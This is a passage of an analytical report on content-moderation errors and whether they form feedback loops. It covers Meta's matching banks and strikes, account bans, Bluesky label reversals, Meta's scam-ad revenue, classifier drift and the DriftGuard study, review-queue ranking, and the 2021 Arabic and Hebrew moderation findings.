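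Meta barred the Board from publishing how many copies the software removed, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Appeal rates elsewhere allow a rough guess. If users appealed 2.9% of the removals, as on YouTube in spring 2020, the software removed about 7,400 copies. If they appealed 9.5%, as they did for ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, it removed about 2,300.

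The case fails the second part of the loop test because the successful appeals never changed the bank. The number of wrongful removals depended on how many people posted the cartoon.

A bank could produce a true feedback loop if software added each near-match as a new entry. Every slightly altered copy would then widen the range of pictures the bank matched. Since the cartoon imitated the crest of the Colombian police, such a bank might eventually have led to the removal of the real crest. At Meta, human reviewers choose the entries, which prevents this as long as they judge each picture for themselves. Meta's banks can also include guidance for reviewers, which could lead them to defer to the original mistake, though most evidently didn't, since 98% of the appeals succeeded.

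The bank lacked a useful feedback loop, in which successful appeals lead to fewer mistakes. Meta later said that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts so that staff can review the entry. The pause begins after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough.

A breaker that trips after ten successful appeals would probably have tripped after the first ten or eleven of the 215 appeals in the cartoon case. But if only 2% of authors appeal, the software will have removed about 500 copies before the breaker trips. The breaker works best for pictures whose owners know they can appeal and do so.

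The Board asked Meta to publish how often it mistakenly adds harmless content to its banks, broken down by policy. Meta refused, partly because a later stage of moderation may fix an earlier error. That is a fair point about moderation as a whole but a poor defence of the banks, because in this case the later stage corrected the error for 210 posts without removing its cause.

### How strikes add up

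Wrongful removals do more harm when each one also adds a strike. If software wrongly removes a share f of an innocent user's posts, and the user posts n times before the first strike expires, the expected number of strikes is λ = n × f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least k strikes is approximately

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Meta's rules list a 30-day ban on posting at the tenth strike, and strikes last a year. For someone who posts 1,000 times a year and never breaks a rule, the formula gives these results if every removal brings a strike:

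| Share of posts wrongly removed | Expected strikes in a year | Chance of at least ten strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |
| 2% | 20 | 99.5% |

Raising the error rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, makes a ban about five million times as likely. A platform can therefore have a low average error rate and still ban many innocent people if its errors fall mainly on users whose language or subject its software handles badly. Successful appeals make a ban less likely. If the user in the third row contests every removal and wins half the time, the expected number of strikes falls to five and the chance of a ban drops from 54% to 3%.

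Real errors are correlated, which makes bans more likely for some people. A shop that posts similar pictures every day may trigger the same classifier repeatedly. A single wrong entry in a matching bank can remove several of a user's old posts at once. In the Colombian case, Meta reversed the removals, strikes and account restrictions only after the Board had selected the case.

Adding up strikes creates a feedback loop if the platform treats past strikes as evidence that a new post is bad. The count alone is not a loop, because a strike need not affect how the software judges the next post. Suppose software wrongly removes one innocent post in 200. An innocent user then takes 2,000 posts, on average, to collect ten strikes. If each strike raises the error rate by a quarter of its original level, the average falls to about 1,080 posts. This meets all three parts of the test, since the first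 mistake changes the user's record, the record changes later decisions, and those decisions are more often wrong. Some platforms consider an account's history, but there is no public measurement of how often this leads to wrongful bans.

### Account bans at Meta in 2026

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July 2026 New York Times report on people who had lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review.

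Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to an American regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have classified it correctly and Meta may have blamed the wrong person, an error that a more accurate classifier would not prevent.

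Someone can lose an account immediately over an accusation this serious, without a series of strikes. We therefore can't tell much from these cases about how often small errors add up to a ban, but they show what happens when an appeal fails to correct a mistake.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, and that its newer AI makes fewer mistakes than human staff. The first claim means these bans are not evidence against the newer AI, but it doesn't show that the bans were correct or who or what decided the appeals. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated. When Meta announced in March that AI would take on more of this work, it said that people would keep a key role in appeals against the loss of an account, which does not rule out an automated refusal.

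Complaints continued after the summer. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, published in October, describes Jasmine Ault, who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts holding 20 years of personal data and could reach only chatbots at Meta. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The petition shows widespread frustration, but neither it nor Ault's case shows how many bans were wrong, because journalists choose striking cases and people who deserved a ban may also sign.

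None of these cases demonstrates a feedback loop. The closest is that of an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and then restored a second time. This would be a feedback loop if the first ban affected his record in a way that made the second more likely. But the second ban may equally have been a separate mistake about copyright.

The Oversight Board examined Meta's account bans for the first time in 2026. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the Board had "due process concerns". *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that the Board saw "serious questions" about how Meta deactivates accounts. The account in that case had posted threats against a journalist, so the decision is not evidence that Meta bans innocent people. The case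 is relevant to how errors accumulate, because users who cannot tell how many strikes they have, or how many lead to a ban, have less reason to contest an early mistake before it counts towards a harsher penalty.

### Two software faults

Some wrongful bans have a simpler cause, such as a software bug. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported in July that the bug may have led to around 8,200 mistaken bans on Discord, a chat service.

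The total number of mistaken bans cannot rule out a feedback loop, and daily figures would be more informative. If the fault affected a fixed share of accounts, the daily number of mistaken bans would roughly follow the number of accounts the system checked. If each ban made others more likely, for example because the system also suspected the banned person's contacts, mistaken bans would rise faster than the number of accounts checked.

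The bug at Meta in late 2025 was brief, and Meta says its rate of mistakes was otherwise steady that quarter. A fault that short may barely change a quarterly average. If wrongful removals doubled for three days out of 92, the total for the quarter would rise by only about 3%. But the effect on users could last much longer, because a strike counts for a year. Unless Meta cancelled the strikes from the mistaken removals, someone who received three during the bug would have remained closer to a ban until late 2026.

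### Reversed labels on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels and their reversals as open data, so outsiders can count corrections themselves. Depending on the label and the reader's settings, the app hides a post, covers it with a warning or just displays the label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* counted 206,724 reversed labels on posts. The service applied about 15.7 million labels to posts in 2025, so it reversed about 1.3% of them if all the counted reversals were of labels from that year.

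Some reversals came within a day of the post, while others took more than six weeks:

| Label | Usual effect | Median time from posting to label | Median time from posting to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Warning | 10 seconds | 21 hours |
| Graphic media | Warning | 5 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Sexual | Warning | 6 seconds | 3.4 days |
| Rude | Hidden | 8.4 days | 12 to 15 days |
| Intolerant | Warning | 13 days | 12 to 15 days |
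| Spam | Hidden | 2 seconds | 44 to 47 days |
| General warning | Warning | 8 seconds | 44 to 47 days |

The last column overstates how long some posts carried a wrong label, because the researchers measured from the moment of posting. This hardly matters for spam, which the service usually labels within seconds. An innocent post labeled as spam typically stayed hidden for about six weeks, and few people would still have been looking for it by then. The service usually takes more than a week to label rude posts, so it may have reversed many of the wrong labels within days of applying them. Subtracting the median time to label from the median time to reversal would not give the exact duration, because the posts whose labels were reversed may differ from the rest.

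The share of wrong labels may be higher than the 1.3% reversal rate. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels they checked, but their sample contained about 111 posts from each of nine categories, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. Pornography accounts for about 71% of the labels in those categories, and the researchers agreed with every pornography label they checked. Weighting each category by its real size raises agreement to about 95%. The other 5% would be about 490,000 labels, more than twice the number of reversals.

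That estimate is rough. If 2% of the pornography labels were wrong, a sample of 111 would still contain no errors about one time in ten, and the true total would be about 150,000 higher. The researchers also disagreed with nearly half of the "rude" labels. But they read replies without the surrounding conversations, so Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons the researchers could not see.

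Some reversals correct mistakes that this check would miss, because the researchers asked only whether a post was safe or unsafe, not whether it had the right label. Bluesky has a separate label for sexual drawings and other art, which the app shows by default. According to the company's report on 2024, it mostly applied this label when artists appealed against an automated one. Moving a drawing from "porn" to this milder label is a useful correction for the artist, even though both labels count as unsafe.

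Most of the reversed labels belong to categories that software applies automatically. The researchers suggest that the software made mistakes and the posts' authors complained. This is plausible, but software also applies most of the labels, so it would account for most reversals even if it were as accurate as people. The reversals also give no information about authors who never noticed a label or never complained.

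Judging by Bluesky's published code, these corrections don't automatically improve later decisions. A commercial classifier from Hive AI scores each picture, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 produces a self-harm label. Reversing the label on one post doesn't change the rule, so the next similar picture will probably get the same label. As with the Colombian cartoon, the system fails the second part of the loop test, and its errors don't grow or shrink on their own.

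The code dates from 2024, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since. Its staff could also adjust a threshold after many reversals, or Hive could retrain its classifier on the corrections. Researchers could check the public data for signs of either change. If Bluesky kept labelling and then unlabelling the same kinds of picture month after month, its appeals would be correcting individual posts without improving the classifier or its thresholds.

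## When do platforms remove too little, and why does it last?

Users who lose a post or an account usually know it and can complain, but people who see a scam may not recognise it, and the scammer has no reason to report it. Platforms therefore face much less pressure to fix under-removal than wrongful removal, and can leave rule-breaking material up for years. The best-documented case is scam advertising at Meta, where internal documents suggest that the company did not remove more ads partly because it would have lost revenue.

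### Scam advertising at Meta

In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents written between 2021 and 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. "Higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed them 15 billion times a day.

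Meta's software estimated the probability that each advertiser was committing fraud, but the company banned only those at 95% or higher. Under the cost rule, that threshold is right if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a miss, because 19 / (19 + 1) is 0.95. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being scammers. Banning them all would stop about 900 scammers and shut out about 100 honest businesses. The 100 wrongful bans, weighted by 19, would count for 1,900, while missing the 900 scammers would count for only 900, so Meta would ban none of the advertisers.

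Meta instead added a "penalty bid" to its ad auctions, which made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win ad space. Suppose a suspect used to win 1,000 auctions at $1 each, and the penalty raises the price to $1.50 and cuts the wins to 600. Users see 40% fewer of the suspect's ads, but Meta's income from them falls by only 10%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

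The penalty makes the 95% threshold a little less lopsided, because suspects who aren't banned still pay higher prices. If those prices prevent half the harm a scammer does, and harm an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would, the threshold is right when a wrongful ban is about 11 times as bad as missing a scammer.

A high ratio can be reasonable because a wrongful ban may ruin a small business, but Meta did not apply the same caution to everyone. According to the documents, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising.

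According to the documents, the team that vetted questionable advertisers in the first half of 2025 was also not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge noted that this limit counted revenue lost by correctly blocking scam ads as well as by blocking harmless ads by mistake.

Such a limit also doesn't grow with the amount of fraud. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the $135 million limit was about 4% of that income. If fraud had doubled, the limit would have covered only about 2%, however good the software was.

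Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It probably did not cover all of Meta's enforcement either, because Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Meeting that target while losing only 0.15% of revenue would be very hard unless other advertisers bought nearly all the ad space that banned advertisers had used.

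### Fines, Taiwan and China

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. According to one document, six months' income from the legally riskiest of these ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. A penalty that small relative to income hardly changes the threshold in the cost rule.

Taiwan set a much larger penalty. Its regulators ordered platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, according to a Reuters article of 31 December 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam ads. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads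 by a smaller amount, up to 29%.

Some of the improvement made things worse in other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to people elsewhere. According to an internal document, this recovered some of the revenue but also moved the harm.

Routing was part of the problem in China. Meta sells most of its advertising there through large agencies, according to a Reuters article of 15 December 2025. When software flagged an agency's ad, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. In a sample from May 2025, 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and more than 75% of that spending came from accounts with this protection.

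In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Still, the change in Meta's effort is enough to explain why the share fell and then rose, without a feedback loop.

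### People who click on scams

The documents do describe one likely feedback loop. According to Reuters, people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses ads to suit each user's apparent interests. This passes all three parts of the loop test: showing someone a scam may produce a click, the click changes what the system shows next, and the person then sees more scams. The loop runs through the software that targets ads, not the classifier that looks for fraud. The classifier could therefore keep catching the same share of scams while the rest reached more of the people likely to fall for them.

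Small differences between people could become large ones. Suppose everyone would see 10 scam ads a week without the loop, and each click adds 10 more the following week. If c is the share of scam ads a person clicks on, the weekly number settles at

10 / (1 − 10c)

Someone who clicks on 2% of these ads ends up seeing 12.5 a week, and someone who clicks on 8% ends up seeing 50. The second person is four times as likely to click on any one ad but clicks 16 times as often, four times a week instead of once a month. For someone who clicks on 10% or more, the number of ads they see keeps rising until something else limits it.

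These figures are invented, and the reporting doesn't give the real size of the effect. It may be much weaker than in this example, because someone who clicks on an ad for a fake investment will also see more ads from genuine banks. Banning one advertiser would not end the loop if other scammers wanted to reach the same people.

### Meta's reply and later figures

Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, called the 10% figure misleading at a March 2026 briefing without giving another, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Davy argues that companies would find it harder to dismiss leaked estimates like this one if they had to publish their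 own.

Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months. The total for 2025 reached 159 million, of which Meta removed 92% before anyone reported them. That 92% is a proactive rate, so it leaves out every scam that neither software nor users found. The 159 million is a count of ads, so it can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which is a count of views.

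The fall in user reports is better evidence that scams became rarer, but reports would also fall if users gave up reporting, or if the targeting system increasingly showed scams to people who didn't recognise them.

Banned scammers can also come back. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) acknowledges that disrupting threats "displaces" them but rarely eliminates them. It describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Removing accounts does little lasting damage to a scammer who has spares. Verifying advertisers should make spare accounts harder to use. Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March.

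On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk, and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be about $9.9 billion, more than the $7 billion a year it was earning from higher-risk scam ads.

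### Reports that nobody reviews

User reports should catch some of what software misses, but only if the platform acts on them. In March 2020, Facebook warned that it had too few moderators to review every report. Three years later it was still closing some without human review, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*. It told users that the reason was a high volume of reports. Meta said it chose reports for human review partly by how serious the threat was and how widely the post was likely to spread. It declined to say how many reports it closed unreviewed.

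The Axios reporter had flagged several anti-transgender comments on their own post. Facebook removed none of them, deciding that some broke no rules and closing the reports on others without review. After the reporter contacted its press office, Facebook removed all but three of the comments. At least one of those it removed was from a report it had closed without review. This is one person's experience, and Facebook had reason to be more generous once its press office was involved, but it shows that reports closed without review can contain real violations.

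When a closed report was valid, the mistake is hard to detect for two reasons. The post gets no label, so the software that ranked the report as low-risk gets no evidence that it was wrong. The post also barely affects prevalence, because Meta's criteria select posts that few people are likely to see. Suppose Facebook closes 1,000 such reports, 100 of them are valid, and each of those posts gets 30 views. Together they add only 3,000 views to a total in the billions, although each post may matter a great deal to the person it insults.

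Reports about scams fared even worse. An internal document from 2023 estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Meta aimed to reduce that to 75%. Reuters described a case from late 2024 in which a Canadian air force recruiter's hacked account began to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. The account stayed up for over a month, and a former colleague lost C$40,000.

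Reporting has changed in some ways since 2023. In the EU, the DSA lets people complain when a platform rejects their report, and in early 2025 Facebook removed the content after about a tenth of these complaints. Reports also matter more now, because in January 2025 Meta decided to wait for a report before acting on less serious violations. But Meta still lets software settle some reports without human review, and the Commission's December finding suggests that reporting scam ads remains difficult.

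### Coded wording

A classifier can also miss more violations because people have changed how they write. Users who know that a filter blocks an insult may replace it with a misspelling, an emoji or an innocent-looking word. The model then performs worse because new posts differ from the ones it was trained on, a problem known as drift.

Removal counts may not reveal it. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abuse in plain wording but only 10% of abuse in code, and that coded abuse spreads as follows:

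| Month | Plain abuse | Coded abuse | Removed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 2 | 950 | 400 | 800 | 550 | 59% |
| 3 | 900 | 800 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 4 | 850 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,250 | 39% |

The platform removes 800 posts every month while the number it misses rises sixfold. If the classifier wrongly flags the same number of innocent posts each month, precision doesn't change either. These numbers were chosen to keep removals level. If people switched to coded language without posting more abuse, removals would fall, and the platform might conclude that abuse was declining.

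Slang changes for many reasons, so drift does not always involve a feedback loop. But enforcement can cause drift by giving people a reason to use coded language. Retraining makes the problem worse if the platform treats unreviewed posts as harmless, as in the earlier example of a coded insult, but helps if reviewers label enough of the coded posts.

### DriftGuard

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect drift and update a model in response. Their system compares new posts with older ones and raises an alarm if any of several measures changes by more than a set amount. The measures cover the text, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the share of posts it classifies as toxic, and the share that are toxic but missed.

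In the first test, a model trained on older posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments, judged 6,500 comments from 2017. The share it flagged as toxic fell by 0.1 percentage points, but the share that were toxic but not flagged rose by 1.2 points. Counting only the flags would not have revealed this rise. The measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30.

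Only the alarms for identity attacks and missed toxic comments went off. Both depend on human labels, which the data set already contained. Every measure that a platform could calculate without labels stayed below its alarm level. On a live platform, labels may arrive late or never. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models, but did not test them in live use.

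The second test involved a much bigger change. A model trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, a Google unit, judged 3,000 posts from DynaHate, a data set designed to be hard for hate speech classifiers. This time the model's uncertainty and the share of posts it flagged both rose enough to raise an alarm without new labels. The text comparison measure reached 0.28, still just below its alarm level. That level was probably too high, given how different the two data sets are, so text comparison may be more useful than it looks here.

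The researchers then updated each model with 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly from posts it was likely to get wrong. The last column below follows from the accuracy and missed shares they report:

| Test | Model | Recall | Innocent posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Before update | 84.5% | about 22% |
| Civil Comments | After update | 87.8% | about 21% |
| DynaHate | Before update | 71.1% | about 63% |
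| DynaHate | After update | 85.2% | about 71% |

The update made a small but real improvement on Civil Comments, catching more toxic posts without flagging more innocent ones. The result was less impressive on DynaHate, where the updated model flagged most of the innocent posts and classified about 60% of all posts correctly, compared with about 55% if it had flagged everything. The researchers also reset the updated model's threshold to aim for 85% recall on recent posts, while the original model kept a threshold set on the old data. Much of the gain in recall may therefore have come from moving the threshold.

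The choice of examples may matter less than the paper suggests. Xin and colleagues also updated the models with 800 randomly chosen examples, balanced between toxic and harmless, and reported lower recall but fewer missed posts overall. These results can't both be true on the same test set. On DynaHate, recall of 81.7% would mean that about 10% of all posts were toxic and missed, but the paper reports 7.9%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiments support updating a drifting model with recent labels, but they don't support any particular way of choosing them.

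### Misses that leave no record

A missed violation may leave no record beyond the post itself, which looks like any other post in the platform's logs, while a wrongful removal leaves a record of the post, the decision and often an appeal. Davy compares missed violations to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists estimate that figure by surveying people about whether they have been victims. Platforms can estimate missed violations by checking a random sample of posts.

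Outsiders rarely have that option, but fraud is a partial exception because victims may report it to their bank or the police. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. Coded hate speech has no comparable outside record.

Even outside records don't directly give an error rate. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". By Meta's own standard, leaving them up was not under-enforcement. The fault was in the rules, so better detection would not have fixed it.

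Outsiders can also search Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Japanese regulators searched it to see how well Meta was tackling scams. According to the documents in The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Within a few months, they were finding none for days at a time. Meta later used the method in other countries.

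Stone replied that ads deleted this way also disappear from the platform, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. That is true, but the search results improve much more than the platform does. If 100 out of 1,000 scam ads match the regulators' keywords and Meta deletes those 100, the regulators' searches find no scams, but the other 900 are still running.

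## Whose posts reach the wrong reviewer, or none?

In Japan, Meta concentrated on the scam ads that regulators were most likely to find. Every platform also has to choose which posts its reviewers check first. These choices can give some groups worse moderation than others, even if every reviewer applies the same rules. They may also skew the labels used to train classifiers. There is good evidence that platforms have treated groups unequally, but much less that this has distorted the labels.

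### How platforms rank waiting posts

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Facebook built to simulate its review queues before changing them. Every user report or classifier flag creates a job, which joins a queue of similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one region. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a queue and assigns the reviewer its highest-ranked job.

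One way to rank jobs is by "review value", the harm that a review is likely to prevent relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Makhijani and colleagues don't give an exact formula or reveal which one Facebook uses, but one possibility is

value per minute = severity × predicted views / minutes to review

In this invented example, the same reviewers handle posts in both languages:

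| Post | Severity | Predicted views | Minutes to review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death threat in a small language | 50 | 200 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Insult in a large language | 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

The threat is 25 times as severe, but the insult scores four times as high. If there are enough such insults to fill the reviewers' time every day, nobody ever reviews the threat. Makhijani and colleagues recommend predicting views again at the time of review. If the score counts only future views, the threat's score may even fall as it waits, because a post usually gets most of its views early.

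The threat ranks low largely because few people speak the language, and a ranking based on views doesn't account for the share of a community that saw each post. The threat's 200 views could be half of a community of 400 people, while the insult's 10,000 views could be 1% of a community of a million.

Makhijani and colleagues acknowledge that a queue can be "starved" if its reviewers can also work on a more important one. A platform can prevent this by giving jobs extra priority as they wait. For urgent reports, the researchers tested the formula

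priority = p_escalate + α × commit(t)

Here, p_escalate is the predicted probability that the case will need escalation, commit(t) grows with the time the job has waited, and α sets the weight given to waiting time. In the simulation, fewer jobs missed their deadline with a higher α, but the cases that needed escalation waited longer.

A platform can also reserve part of its reviewers' time for less important queues. Makhijani and colleagues simulated 51 queues in one market and compared a strict ranking with a system that reserved 40% of reviews for one group of queues. When reviewers were scarce, the strict ranking produced more total review value. A platform that judges its queues by that total will therefore prefer a strict ranking just when small queues are most likely to go unreviewed. With more reviewers, the reserved system did better, but this is weak support for protecting small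 queues, because the gain came from sooner reaching many valuable jobs in a group that the strict ranking had put last.

Even a slight shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. In another simulation, moving one queue to a team in Texas raised the share of time the team was busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

A post that nobody reviews gets no label from the queue, so a language whose queue gets too little reviewer time could end up with a poor classifier. This is an inference, because Makhijani and colleagues did not measure the effect on training data. They also say that Facebook divides reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labelling posts for training. If the training work covers small languages properly, their classifiers need not suffer when few posts in their queues are reviewed.

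### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The best-documented case of unequal review comes from Israel and Palestine. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by Meta's decisions, examined internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

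BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew, but it wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Its software also detected potentially rule-breaking Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to two causes. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and its rules on dangerous organisations drew on American lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on Muslim organisations.

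The second cause was Meta's rules, not routing. Hamas governed Gaza, and the rules made no exception for praising a banned group's work in government. Palestinians could therefore break the rules in ordinary political discussion, and better reviewers would not have changed that.

Routing probably made things worse. On peak days, Meta had up to ten times as many cases as usual and too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. It had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. Arabic has many dialects, and BSR suspected that posts in Palestinian Arabic had gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. But it listed this only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, and did not estimate how many posts went to the wrong reviewer.

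BSR also thought that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers who lacked the necessary language skills and cultural knowledge. According to BSR, the training data "likely reproduces" these reviewers' errors. This is the clearest suggestion in the public cases that bad routing led to bad labels, but BSR inferred the link. Meta could have tested this by having Palestinian reviewers relabel a sample of the training posts.

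Even if BSR was right, the errors would not necessarily have grown. If reviewers misread a dialect at a constant rate, they pass a constant error to the classifier. A feedback loop would also require the classifier to send them more innocent Palestinian posts, which they would then wrongly confirm as violations. The urn model of police patrols has a similar loop, but BSR did not look for one here.

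The per-user comparison is also limited because it reflects how often each group's posts are flagged as well as how often those flags are wrong. Suppose a platform flags 40 posts per 1,000 Arabic speakers and 10 per 1,000 Hebrew speakers, and a tenth of the flags in each language are wrong. Arabic speakers then face four times as many mistakes per person, although flags are equally reliable in both languages. BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and it published no error rates because it judged Meta's data unsuitable for detailed disclosure. Its findings are good evidence that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but weaker evidence that decisions about Arabic posts were less accurate.

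### False strikes and a blocked hashtag

Many wrongful removals also came with strikes. BSR called these "false" strikes a key problem in May 2021 because they reduced how many people saw and engaged with a user's posts. Activists and journalists lost part of their audience when they most needed it. Users who didn't appeal kept their strikes. Meta told people when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds, so some had no way of knowing about the penalty.

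Some posts lost reach for reasons other than strikes. During the crisis, Meta deliberately limited the spread of repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine, whatever their content. Two faults also affected Instagram stories around the world on 5 and 6 May.

The Intercept concluded from BSR's findings that wrongful censorship had led to more wrongful censorship. This is true in the sense that a mistaken removal could also reduce the audience for the user's later posts, but that reduced reach is a further penalty for the first mistake rather than a new mistake. In a feedback loop, users with false strikes would have more of their later posts wrongly removed, and BSR did not report this.

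A separate mistake hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. People were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. An outsourced worker had added it to a block list while copying terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. As with the Colombian cartoon, one bad entry affected many innocent posts without a feedback loop.

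### What Meta changed and what its critics dispute

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) said in its first response that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and now required its own experts to approve additions to block lists. It warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes a lot of data.

A year later, Meta (2023) marked the work on Hebrew classifiers as complete. It had also eased its penalties on Facebook, restricting posting from the seventh strike instead of the second. After reviewing two years of data, it concluded that sending posts to reviewers by dialect would make its moderation of serious Arabic content more precise. This supports BSR's suspicion about routing, although Meta published no figures. BSR had also asked Meta to consider a separate classifier for each dialect, but Meta chose to add software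 that identifies the dialect. That software helps with routing but doesn't determine whether a post breaks a rule.

According to the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, Meta admitted internally soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 that it was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because the classifier had too little data. The shortage of data therefore affected enforcement, but its cause is unclear. One possible cause is a feedback loop, since reviewers may have seen and labelled fewer hostile posts in Hebrew during the years without a classifier. Another is that Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic.

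It was also unclear how well Meta measured its mistakes in Hebrew. According to a Guardian report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, internal documents showed that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

Some of the later changes were to the rules. Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", allowed more political discussion and stopped giving strikes for some unclear references. These changes could reduce wrongful penalties even if posts still reached the wrong reviewers.

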